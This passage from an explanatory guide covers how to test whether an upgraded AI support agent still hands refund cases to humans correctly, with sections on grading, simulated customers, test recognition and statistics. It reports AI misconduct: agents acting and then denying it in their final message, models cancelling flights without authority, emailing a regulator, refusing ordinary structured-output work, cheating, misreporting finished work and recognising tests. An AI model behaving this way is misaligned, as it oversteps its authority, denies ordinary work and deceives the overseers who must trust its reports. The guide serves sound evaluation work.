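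When the labels differ, the experts need to find out why. If one of them overlooked a line in the policy, they correct the label. If the case omits something they need, such as the date of purchase, they add it and label the case again. If the policy is unclear, its owner has to decide what it means, and until then the case belongs in the disputed group. A majority vote would hide an unclear policy, since two of three experts can agree on a reading that the company never chose.

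People still have to check cases that software writes. An automated pipeline produced the pairs in *AgentAbstain*, replayed the solutions and had other models look for flaws. Three people then each reviewed 100 of the pairs and judged 94 to 98 of them well designed. At a similar error rate, a set of 300 pairs would include 6 to 18 doubtful ones.

### Scoring what the agent did

For each run, the company records five things:

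1. whether the agent called the transfer tool and the call succeeded;
2. whether it also did something that it should have left to staff;
3. when it handed the case over;
4. what reason it gave;
5. whether the human received enough information to take over.

A grader can answer the first two questions from the log of tool calls. *SCOPE* (2026) has a sensible rule for graders that read only the agent's reply. A transfer to a live agent counts as connecting the customer to a human, but a phone number or a link to the help centre doesn't. The rule also accepts a statement that a human will get in touch, but a grader needs the log to check whether the agent arranged this contact.

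Checking the log can also reveal actions that the agent denies in its final message. In 115 runs of *AgentAbstain*, agents acted and then claimed to have held back. A grader that read only the final message would have passed all 115, but checking the log as well caught 98. On one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

The scorer should time the handoff from the moment the deciding fact becomes available. In the 110 euro case that is the first message, and in the half-flown trip it is when the agent opens the reservation. The scorer should also note whether the agent ever saw the fact. In *AgentAbstain* tasks where the problem appeared partway through, 74% of failures came after a tool had shown it to the agent. Results from Wang and colleagues at Alibaba suggest that late handoffs may also help the customer less.

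The stated reason helps to catch lucky passes. An agent that transfers the 110 euro claim because grinders are fragile has handed over the right case, but it may keep the next claim that is over the limit. The information handed over should let a colleague who hasn't read the chat see who the customer is, what they want, what the agent has already done and what remains to be decided.

| What the agent does with the 110 euro claim | Score |
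|---|---|
| Transfers at once, giving the amount, the order and the limit | Pass |
| Tries four times to talk the customer down to 100 euros, then transfers | Pass, but late |
| Transfers with the note "customer needs help" | Pass, with too little information |
| Announces a transfer but never calls the tool | Missed handoff |
| Gives the customer the helpline number | Missed handoff |
| Pays 110 euros, then transfers | Fail, because it took a decision reserved for staff |

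It is better to keep these results separate than to combine them into one score. *AutoMetrics* (2025) includes a five-point scale for an airline agent's transfers. A middling score on that scale covers both missed exceptions and unnecessary transfers, so a new model could replace one fault with the other and still get the same score.

### Keeping the simulated customer and the grader fixed

The model that plays the customer can also change the result. If a new version of that model waits longer before mentioning the amount, the agent will hand over later even if the agent hasn't changed. The company should therefore keep the customer's model and instructions the same across tests, including how the customer responds to a transfer. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, requires some simulated callers to turn down a transfer. The others accept and must stay on the line until the agent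 says the transfer is happening. If they hung up as soon as they agreed, the agent might never get a chance to call the transfer tool.

Fixed scripts are easier to repeat, but the customer can't answer an unexpected question. They work best for short cases like the grinder claim.

The agent's own settings matter just as much. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then tested whether it would take extra resources or access for itself. With reasoning switched on, its answers were almost as good as those of a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the right answer 30 percentage points less often. A company that runs its agent with little reasoning should therefore test it with little reasoning.

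The tester must also confirm which model did the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 sometimes handed a task to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through, and that the switch appeared in a separate log event, not in the response.

An AI grader is most useful for the things a log doesn't show, such as whether the reason made sense. People should label a sample of its decisions without seeing its verdicts. Raw agreement can make the grader look better than it is, so the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

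$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Suppose the people and the grader each approve 80 of 100 stated reasons and agree on 84 verdicts. Chance alone would give 68% agreement, so kappa is only 0.5. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a similar gap on a common benchmark, where agreement was 85% but kappa was about 0.48.

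Narrow questions help an AI grader score replies accurately. In Kaplan's comparison, an AI grader and reviewers agreed on whether the reply refused or complied for 71 of 72 replies. The grader was less reliable when the tested model had misunderstood the question, because the grader still assigned the reply to one of the available answers. Letting the grader answer "unclear" and sending those cases to a person should reduce that problem.

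A grader that passes this check can still change later. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI graders mark 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. Every change of version shifted the marks, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Re-marking the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. A provider also withdrew one grader during the study.

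The remedy is a fixed set of old transcripts with human labels, which the grader rescores at regular intervals. The agent can't alter old transcripts, so if the scores move by more than chance, the grader must have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used such a set to detect a change of grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and correctly attributed the shift in scores to the grader in all 60 runs.

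*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing the new grader on such a set before a planned replacement. If the new grader can't tell good answers from bad, the company shouldn't use it. If it ranks the answers differently from the old grader, the old transcripts need new scores. A simple correction is enough only when all the scores have moved together.

### Leaks, easy cases and changed policies

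Cases can leak through everyday work. A developer might see the agent fail the 110 euro case and add it to the instructions as an example. The agent then passes the next run, but its judgement may be no better. Cases can also end up in a model's training data, especially if somebody publishes them. For GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity tests, OpenAI built a new set from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months because it was concerned that models might have been trained on older ones.

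A company can keep a private reserve of cases that nobody uses to adjust prompts and that it runs only before an upgrade. If the agent does much better on the everyday set than on an equally hard reserve, a leak is a likely cause. But the reserve is no longer completely private once the company sends it to a model that someone else hosts. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention rule would have exposed its private questions.

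A set can also become too easy. In *AgentAbstain*, 36% of the tasks that models should have carried out couldn't separate one model from another, because all 17 models completed them. Anthropic called one of its tests of AI-run influence campaigns inconclusive partly because the model's scores had reached the top of the scale. Easy cases are still worth keeping, since a new model that fails one needs urgent attention. But the company needs harder cases to see improvement, perhaps with the deciding fact deep in a long order history. If every model fails a case, the experts should check the label first.

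Policy changes can make labels wrong. If the refund limit rises to 150 euros, an agent that correctly pays the 110 euro claim will appear to have missed a handoff. Each label should include the policy clause and its date, so somebody can find every affected case when the clause changes. Both models then need scores on the corrected set.

### When the model recognises a test

Newer models are often better at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best within each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

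Some models also say, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that in Apollo Research's tests, the model's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not strong evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models.

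A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguished tests from real use in their internal activity.

Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Kaplan found that the most test-like questions revealed as much drift as the others, and cites work by Knecht and colleagues (2026) in which models that mentioned a test behaved much as they did otherwise. When recognition does have an effect, its direction is hard to predict. Researchers writing on OpenAI's alignment blog note that a model can correctly spot a safety test yet wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction. A refund agent that suspects a test might transfer the 90 euro claim to look careful, or pay the 110 euro claim to look capable. If a new version recognises more of the cases as tests than its predecessor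 did, that could explain part of any change in its scores.

The easiest precaution is to remove obvious clues that a case is a test, such as an order number that begins with TEST, and to run the cases in the same harness as live work. The cases also need variety. Willison (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because the set consisted of many similar versions of three scenarios and the model often recognised them. Fifty rewordings of the grinder claim could have the same weakness.

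More elaborate ways of disguising a test help only a little. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the tested model criticise each step of a simulated scenario, and revised the step until it looked more like real use. They then showed the model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked it to pick the more realistic one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test half the time.

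| Model | Picked the ordinary test | Picked the disguised test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Disguising the tests also changed what they measured, most of all for GPT-5.5. In the ordinary tests, that model sometimes took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it couldn't reach a human. The disguised tests gave it someone to contact, and it raised the problem through the normal channels. Disguising a boundary pair can similarly add a fact that changes the right answer, so experts should recheck the labels afterwards.

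Replaying real conversations greatly reduces the need to disguise test cases. Williams and colleagues gave a new model the opening of an old conversation and had it write the next reply. They found that models took these replays for tests about as rarely as they did live traffic. But the method usually covers only one reply, and simulated tools may not behave like real ones. For one form of cheating by GPT-5.4, the method predicted a rate 21 times too low, mostly because the simulation differed from live use. An agent that must look up an order before deciding whether to transfer a case would be especially hard to replay faithfully.

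A company can also find out what makes its tests recognizable to a model. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) ran tasks from real use in the institute's test environment. If real tasks look like tests to a model only when they run there, the environment probably needs more work than the wording of the cases.

Replacing cases regularly makes them less likely to leak or be recognised, though a model can still recognise the general style of a test. *AgentAbstain*'s pipeline can generate new cases on demand, but people have to label them, and they may be easier or harder than the ones they replace. It makes sense to change perhaps a fifth of the set at a time and to run both models on the old and new cases before retiring any. Otherwise, a model could appear better only because the new cases are easier.

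## Telling a real change from chance

Two models will nearly always get different scores on the same canary cases, and so will two runs of one model. Before a company attributes a difference to an upgrade, it has to work out how large a difference chance alone could produce. That depends mostly on how many cases it used and whether it tested both models on the same ones.

### What 24 cases can show

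Adelante's *Which models can actually run a support desk?* (2026) gives the SupportAgentBench results, in which GPT-5.2 transferred 20 of the 24 cases that needed a human and GPT-5.4 transferred all 24. A rise from 83% to 100% looks decisive. But suppose the two models were equally good, and the four misses could have fallen anywhere among the 48 attempts. The chance that all four would fall on GPT-5.2 is

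$$\frac{24}{48}\times\frac{23}{47}\times\frac{22}{46}\times\frac{21}{45}\approx 0.055$$

The calculation also includes the chance of four misses by GPT-5.4 and none by GPT-5.2, since that result would have been just as striking. This brings the total to 0.11, which is the p-value from Fisher's exact test: the chance of a split at least this uneven if the models were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

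A p-value of 0.11 doesn't mean that there is an 11% chance the models are equally good, or that the rise is due to chance. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that Fisher's test is overly cautious on small samples. They prefer a Bayesian method, which treats every possible handoff rate as equally likely at first, then updates on the results. On these figures, their method gives a 97.5% probability that GPT-5.4 is better. The rise is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

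The next table applies Fisher's test to five upgrades in Adelante's results, using counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Upgrade | Required transfers, of 24 | p | Needless transfers, of 120 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 20 → 24 | 0.11 | 10 → 10 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 24 → 24 | 1.00 | 10 → 6 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | 19 → 21 | 0.70 | 18 → 7 | 0.03 |
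| Gemini 3 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 21 → 23 | 0.61 | 12 → 14 | 0.84 |
| Kimi K2.6 to K2.7 Code | 23 → 21 | 0.61 | 12 → 11 | 1.00 |

Only the fall in Sonnet's needless transfers has a p-value below 0.05. At nine percentage points, it is smaller than GPT-5.4's 17-point rise, but the evidence for it is stronger because it is based on 25 needless transfers, compared with four misses for GPT.

If an agent hands over all 24 must-hand-over cases in a test, the company can be 95% confident only that the agent's true miss rate is below about 12%. An agent that misses 12% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of handing over all 24, since $0.88^{24}\approx 0.05$.

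To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 2%, the company needs 149 cases without a miss, the smallest $n$ for which $0.98^n$ is below 0.05. When there are no misses, 3 divided by the number of cases is a good estimate of the upper limit on the miss rate. If the agent misses one case, the company needs 236 cases in total. Even an agent with a true miss rate of 1% would get through 149 cases without a miss only 22% of the time.

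Bowyer and colleagues show that the usual formula for error bars fails badly on small samples. It multiplies the success rate by the failure rate, so a perfect score gets an error of zero. They recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval instead. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 86% to 100% for 24 out of 24, and from 64% to 93% for 20 out of 24.

### Comparing the models case by case

Suppose a company runs both models on the same 200 must-hand-over cases. The old model hands over 180 and the new one 170.

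| | New model hands over | New model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model hands over** | 166 | 14 |
| **Old model keeps** | 4 | 16 |

If the company compares 90% with 85% as though each model had seen its own 200 cases, an ordinary test of two percentages gives a p-value of 0.13. That test allows for the possibility that one model happened to get harder cases, which can't have happened here because both models got the same ones.

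McNemar's test uses only the 18 flips, meaning cases that the old and new models treated differently, and leaves out the 182 that they treated alike. If neither model were more inclined to hand over, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance of 14 or more losses in 18 flips would then be 1.5%. Doubling it to allow for an equally uneven split the other way gives a p-value of 0.03, so the results that looked inconclusive before are fairly good evidence of a decline.

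Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. Across 25,282 questions, one compressed model flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 8.7%, but its accuracy stayed the same. Another flipped on 9.0% and lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, with a p-value of about 0.00002. Both models flipped about equally often, so only the direction of the flips showed which one had got worse.

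For handoffs, the cases that flipped between versions are worth reading even when losses and gains cancel out. An agent might stop handing over ten stolen-card cases and start handing over ten requests for unusual gift wrapping. Its recall would not change, and McNemar's test would show no significant difference.

Kübler and colleagues count an uneven split only if it shows a decline, which halves the p-value, to 0.015 in the example. This one-sided test makes sense for a company that would act only on a decline, provided it chooses the test before it sees the results.

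They also suggest removing cases that are unlikely to flip, because these cost money to run and add nothing to the test. To find such cases in one large question set, they ran the original model ten times with some added randomness and looked for questions where its success never varied. Nearly half the questions could be removed, and the rest still contained 86% to 89% of the flips that two compressed models produced. In a handoff test, though, the remaining cases can no longer be used to measure overall recall, and the test could miss a serious new fault in the kind of case that the old model always got right.

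A p-value of 0.03 from 18 flips is fragile. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) warns that when few cases differ, a significant result can depend on a handful of them. If the experts decide that two of the 14 lost cases didn't need a human after all, the split becomes 12 to 4 and the p-value rises to 0.08.

Similar cases can distort the result even more. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) points out that McNemar's test treats results from the same task as independent when they aren't. Suppose six of the 14 lost cases are rewordings of one claim for a broken coffee grinder. Those six amount to roughly one piece of evidence, so the company has nine losses and four gains, and the p-value is 0.27.

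### Old against old

An agent can hand over a case in one run and keep it in the next, even when the model hasn't changed. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave Opus 5 the same 18 flawed items twice. The number of rejections was nearly the same, nine and then eight, but the model reached the same verdict on only 11 of the items.

Refusals, which are closer to handoffs, vary in the same way. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small models, five times at each of several temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. A grader labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. At temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% of the requests got different labels across the five runs. At temperature 0, where a model should in theory always give the same reply,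 5% to 12% still did. Some of that variation came from the grader, which occasionally gave identical replies different labels. Larger models may be steadier, but Larsen didn't test any.

Even on a long test, an agent's score can vary by chance from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results from coding agents run ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Someone who ran an old and a new agent once each could easily mistake a gap of that size for progress.

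The company should therefore compare the old model with itself before comparing it with the new one, using at least three runs, as *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026) recommends. Rane graded 3,380 answers from one model after each of three restarts with identical settings. Between any two runs, 25 to 62 answers changed from right to wrong or back. When the two most similar runs defined normal variation, the third run failed the check, although the model had not changed.

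In the example with 200 cases, suppose we run the old model three times, compare each pair of runs, and find 10, 14 and 16 flips, each split about evenly between losses and gains. The new model's 18 flips are only slightly more than usual, but 14 of them are losses, which is far from an even split.

A company should test its agent at the temperature it uses with customers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the behaviour under test. Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature 0 didn't remove the variation and cut one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

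### Five runs of one case are not five cases

Running each case several times gives a better estimate of how often a model hands it over. For each case, the company can then subtract one model's share of runs handed over from the other's, and average the differences across all cases.

Counting every run as a new case makes the evidence for a change look stronger than it is. Suppose the company runs each model five times on 200 cases. The new model always keeps ten cases that the old one always handed over, and always hands over four that the old one always kept. Counting runs gives 50 lost handovers and 20 new ones, with a p-value below 0.001. But the models differ on only 14 cases, split 10 to 4, which gives a p-value of 0.18. The extra runs show that the models really do treat those 14 cases differently, but not how they would treat the next customer's case, which is usually what the company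 wants to know.

Adelante plans to replay the decisive moment in each of its 18 traps ten times per model. The repeats will show how reliably a model resists each trap, but the sample will still contain only 18 traps.

In Miller's example with 198 questions and a model whose answers often vary between runs, one run per question can reliably detect a difference as small as 13.2 percentage points. Ten runs per question lower that to 7.5. By the same formula, no number of runs would lower it below about 6.6, because the set might contain unusually easy or hard questions. After the first few runs, the company would gain more by spending its money on more cases.

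### How many cases to collect

Miller also gives a formula for the number of cases. For handoff tests with one run per case, it comes to roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{f-d^2}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the change that the company wants to detect and $f$ is the share of cases that flip. The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real change of that size at the 0.05 level.

In the example, 9% of cases flipped and recall fell by five points. To detect a fall of that size, the company needs about $7.85 \times (0.09-0.0025)/0.0025$, or 275 cases. With 200, it had about a two-in-three chance of noticing. Detecting a two-point fall with the same share of flips takes about 1,760 cases, since halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

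A given fall is also harder to detect when an upgrade changes the agent's behaviour on more cases. If the behaviour changes on 20% of cases, detecting a five-point fall requires a set of about 620 cases. A new release in the same family may change fewer cases than a model from another provider, in which case a smaller set is enough.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Suppose a company tests only 50 must-hand-over cases. The new model fails to hand over three cases that the old model handed over, and hands over two that the old model didn't, giving a p-value of 1.00. The company correctly reports to management that the upgrade made no significant difference to handoffs, but a test this small would probably have missed a serious decline too. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that a non-significant result is consistent with both equal performance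 and too little data.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The company starts by assuming that the new model is unacceptably worse, and the results have to rule that out. It first sets a margin, meaning the largest decline that it would accept. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the change in recall. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains among $n$ cases, this is approximately

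$$\frac{c-b}{n} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

The new model passes only if the whole interval lies above the margin. The table shows four possible results with a margin of two percentage points.

| Cases | Lost | Gained | McNemar p | Change in recall, 95% interval (points) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | −10.7 to +6.7 | No |
| 200 | 14 | 4 | 0.03 | −9.1 to −0.9 | No |
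| 1,000 | 14 | 12 | 0.85 | −1.2 to +0.8 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 14 | 3 | 0.01 | −1.9 to −0.3 | Yes |

The new model fails the 50-case test because its recall might have dropped by more than ten points. With only five flips, the interval is rough, and Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method would be safer. In the last row, the new model is significantly worse but still passes, because the test shows that the decline is smaller than the company said it would accept. If managers are uneasy with that result, they probably set the wrong margin.

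Doctors use the same method to test whether a gentler treatment works nearly as well. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The researchers had decided to accept a result up to eight percentage points worse. The main difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the treatment passed. Using a 90% interval makes the test a little easier to pass.

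### Separate margins for missed and needless handoffs

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a review. Handoffs therefore need two margins, one for recall and one for needless handoffs. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 cases need a human, a missed handoff costs 100 euros on average and a review costs 5. If recall falls by one point, the agent misses one more handoff, which costs 100 euros. If the share of routine cases handed over rises by one point, staff review nine more cases, which costs 45 euros. A company willing to lose 100 euros per 1,000 cases on either count could set a margin of one point for recall and about two for needless handoffs.

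The new model should have to pass separate tests for missed and needless handoffs, so that fewer needless handoffs can't make up for missed ones. For decisions that law or policy reserves for people, the cost calculation doesn't apply, and the margin should be as small as the company can afford to test.

A tighter margin requires more cases. Even if two models are equally good and differ on only 2% of cases, a company needs about 1,570 must-hand-over cases to give the new model an 80% chance of passing with a one-point margin, and about 390 with a two-point margin. A company that has only 200 cases can't make up for the shortage by widening the margin until the new model passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* explains that a margin derived from the results shows which changes those results rule out, but doesn't establish that the remaining changes are harmless.

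Retesting until the model passes is no better. A model that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing once, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. (Live results arrive all the time and call for control charts, which a later section covers.)

Small declines can also add up. If each of five upgrades loses just under two points of recall, all five may pass while the agent ends up almost ten points worse. The company can prevent this by comparing each new model with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. *TAME* (2026) found a related problem in software that repeatedly edits its own prompt. In a stress test with small samples and no required margin of improvement, 45% of accepted edits brought no gain, and in seven of ten runs a later prompt was clearly worse than an earlier one. Requiring an improvement larger than typical chance variation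 prevented such declines, though the strictest version of this requirement led the software to accept no edits in two of the ten runs.

### Many groups of cases at once

A company will usually want separate results for each type of case, such as refunds, fraud and address changes. If it tests 20 types at the 0.05 level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm can be up to 64%. Adelante's results for five upgrades have the same problem, since they involve ten tests and only the fall in Sonnet's needless transfers had a p-value below 0.05.

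The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For ten tests the limit is 0.005, so Sonnet's p-value of 0.03 no longer counts as significant. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest of 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit.

Either correction can make it impossible to detect a change in a small group. With 20 groups, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0025, and McNemar's test can't produce a p-value that low with fewer than ten flipped cases, even if they all flip in the same direction. If the company has only eight fraud cases, and the old model handed off all of them while the new model hands off none, the corrected test still finds no significant change.

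Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to test for a decline across all groups at once. The first pools all the flips and applies McNemar's test, which works best when a model gets slightly worse at everything. The second takes the group with the most striking decline and uses simulated coin tosses to estimate how often chance would produce one as striking in any group. This works best when a model gets worse at only one thing. The third, Fisher's method (not Fisher's exact test), combines the p-values from all the groups and suits cases between those two. The researchers flag a decline if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, which keeps the risk of a false alarm below 15%.

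Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. If a new model must pass in every group, adding groups makes a good model more likely to fail, without making a bad one more likely to pass. A model with a 90% chance of passing in each of ten groups has only about a 35% chance of passing in all ten, if the results are independent. It therefore makes sense to set strict margins for the few groups where a missed handoff would do the most harm, and to use the others mainly to decide where to look more closely.

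The company can quickly check whether the models really differ on a single serious case. Suppose the old model handed over a stolen-card case in all five runs and the new model in none. That gives a p-value of 0.008, but somebody picked the case out of 200 because it looked alarming, so chance is still a possible explanation. The company can run the case ten more times on each model at little cost. If the old model hands it over every time and the new one never does, the p-value from the new runs alone is about 0.00001. The company will then know that handling of this case has changed, though not how many other cases have changed.

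## Testing a new model before it replaces the old one

Suppose the provider is about to retire the refund agent's model and the company has picked a successor. The company can test the successor with a regression suite, the full set of tests it reruns whenever the model or harness changes. It also needs a release gate, a rule that blocks the successor until its results meet limits set in advance.

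1. Freeze the harness. The instructions, tools, permissions and reasoning effort stay as they are in live use, so that only the model differs.
2. Run the old model against itself to see how much its decisions vary by chance.
3. Run both models on the regression suite.
4. Read the flips, starting with the must-hand-over cases that the new model kept.
5. Apply the release gate.
6. Replay recent real cases. The new model sees what customers wrote, but its payment tool is a dummy.
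7. Release the model to a small share of traffic, with a way back.

The amount of variation found in the second step depends heavily on the set-up. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Korean business assistant that chooses among actions such as answering, asking, calling a tool, escalating and refusing. When the same model was restarted on the same hardware, 3.00% of its choices changed on average. With reasoning off and the choice reduced to a single token, only 0.29% changed.

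### Internal rules, risk groups and gates

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose starting with "production contracts", internal rules for how the model must behave, each with a measurable limit. The company groups its tests by the risk they address, and a "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with its limit. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, pass certain mandatory tests, format all its structured output correctly and commit no security violations. A failure in any group blocks the update and triggers a review.

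One study tested seven Claude models: Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Its 25 prompts covered login functions, data validation and structured output, and each was run three to five times by hand through Claude's website.

The login and database functions stayed stable, but the structured output changed considerably. When a prompt left out data, Haiku 3.5 produced the requested JSON (a common format for passing data between programs), while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Changes like these could stop handoffs if the harness has to read a model's structured output before transferring a customer.

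The study shows that grouped tests can find problems, but not how common the problems are. It reports examples instead of pass rates, the researchers chose their limits by intuition, and none of the prompts tested handoffs. The website also didn't show exact model versions. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test and then failed one the next day, which the researchers take as a sign that the model had silently changed. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so the failure may have been chance.

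In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) makes a similar proposal for fields such as healthcare. A compact "frozen" suite covers the core tasks and past failures, and it runs automatically after a change to the model, the prompt templates, the document search method, or a large part of the documents. The new answers may be worded differently, but they must not break a rule that the old ones followed. Zhou also wants the company to decide beforehand which results block a release, which call for further review, and which start an incident response. Otherwise, a team under deadline pressure can find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

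### Why averages hide flips

If the old model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 920, the new model looks better. But it may have fixed 70 cases and broken 50. Researchers call the broken ones negative flips, and usually express them as a share of the cases the old model got right:

$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{\text{cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong}}{\text{cases the old model got right}}$$

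Here the rate is 50/900, or 5.6%. The idea came from image recognition, where Yan and colleagues looked for ways to update a model without breaking what already worked. Xie and colleagues applied it to language models in 2021, and in 2024 Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter that makes a new language model more compatible with its predecessor.

Negative flips occur in ordinary upgrades. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right. With a different prompt, the rate was far higher for upgrades in nearly all the model families.

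An average can also combine gains and losses from different kinds of work. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) reports that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 raised completion of code upgrades from 60% to 100% but lowered the quality score for software architecture from 90% to 78%. The 60% is itself an average over three upgrade tasks, each run five times. Five of Sonnet 4.6's six failures were on one task, where it installed version 1.22.1 every time although the user had asked for 1.22.0.

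A gate that counts flips can prevent such losses, with a small downside. In *AgentDevel*, Zhang (2026) had software repeatedly revise an agent's prompts and code without changing the model. One proposed revision fixed 42 cases and broke 28, and the gate rejected it despite the net gain. In a separate test on web tasks, Zhang removed the gate to measure its effect.

| | With the flip gate | Without it |
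|---|---|---|
| Final test score | 34.2% | 35.0% |
| Rate of working cases broken | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| Releases that broke too many cases | 0 | 4 |

Some of this result follows from the design, since a gate that rejects revisions for breaking cases will let fewer broken cases through. It is more useful to know that the final score was only 0.8 points lower with the gate. For a refund agent, that drop would be worth accepting if the cases it kept from breaking included stolen cards.

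### Predicting which cases will break

If a company could predict the negative flips, it might test only the cases at risk. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that would predict these flips. They compared five pairs of successive open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, plus the larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Some signals measured how confident a model was in its answer, and others measured how much the two models differed, for instance in the probabilities they gave to each word.

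No signal worked best on every kind of task. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions, while differences between the old and new models helped more often on harder mathematics and on code. Combining signals seldom improved on the best one. The old model's hardest cases weren't a reliable guide, particularly on code.

The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. When Qwen2.5 replaced Qwen2 on school mathematics, the confidence signal caught 40.0% of the negative flips and a signal based on differences caught 26.7%. When Gemma 2 replaced Gemma 1.1 on a small programming test, the confidence signal caught none and the difference signal caught 29.4%. Sending a case back also loses any improvement the new model made on it, so only the Gemma example showed a clear overall gain.

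These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered single questions, so an agent's handoffs might be easier or harder to predict. The signals based on differences between models also require the company to run both models, and once it has done that for a case, it can compare what they did. Many of these signals also need internal data that closed providers don't expose.

### Replaying recent cases

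The regression suite contains only situations that somebody thought to include, so the company also needs to try the new model on recent live cases. Providers do this on a much larger scale. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues tested their replay method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. A new model rewrites the last reply of an old conversation, and software then labels any bad behaviour in the new reply.

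For its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Comparing the two replays removes many of the errors that the simulation introduces into both. Comparing the GPT-5.5 replay with GPT-5.5's original behaviour shows how large those errors are. For misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT, such as misreporting finished work, the replayed rate was typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would come out as about 15 or 7.

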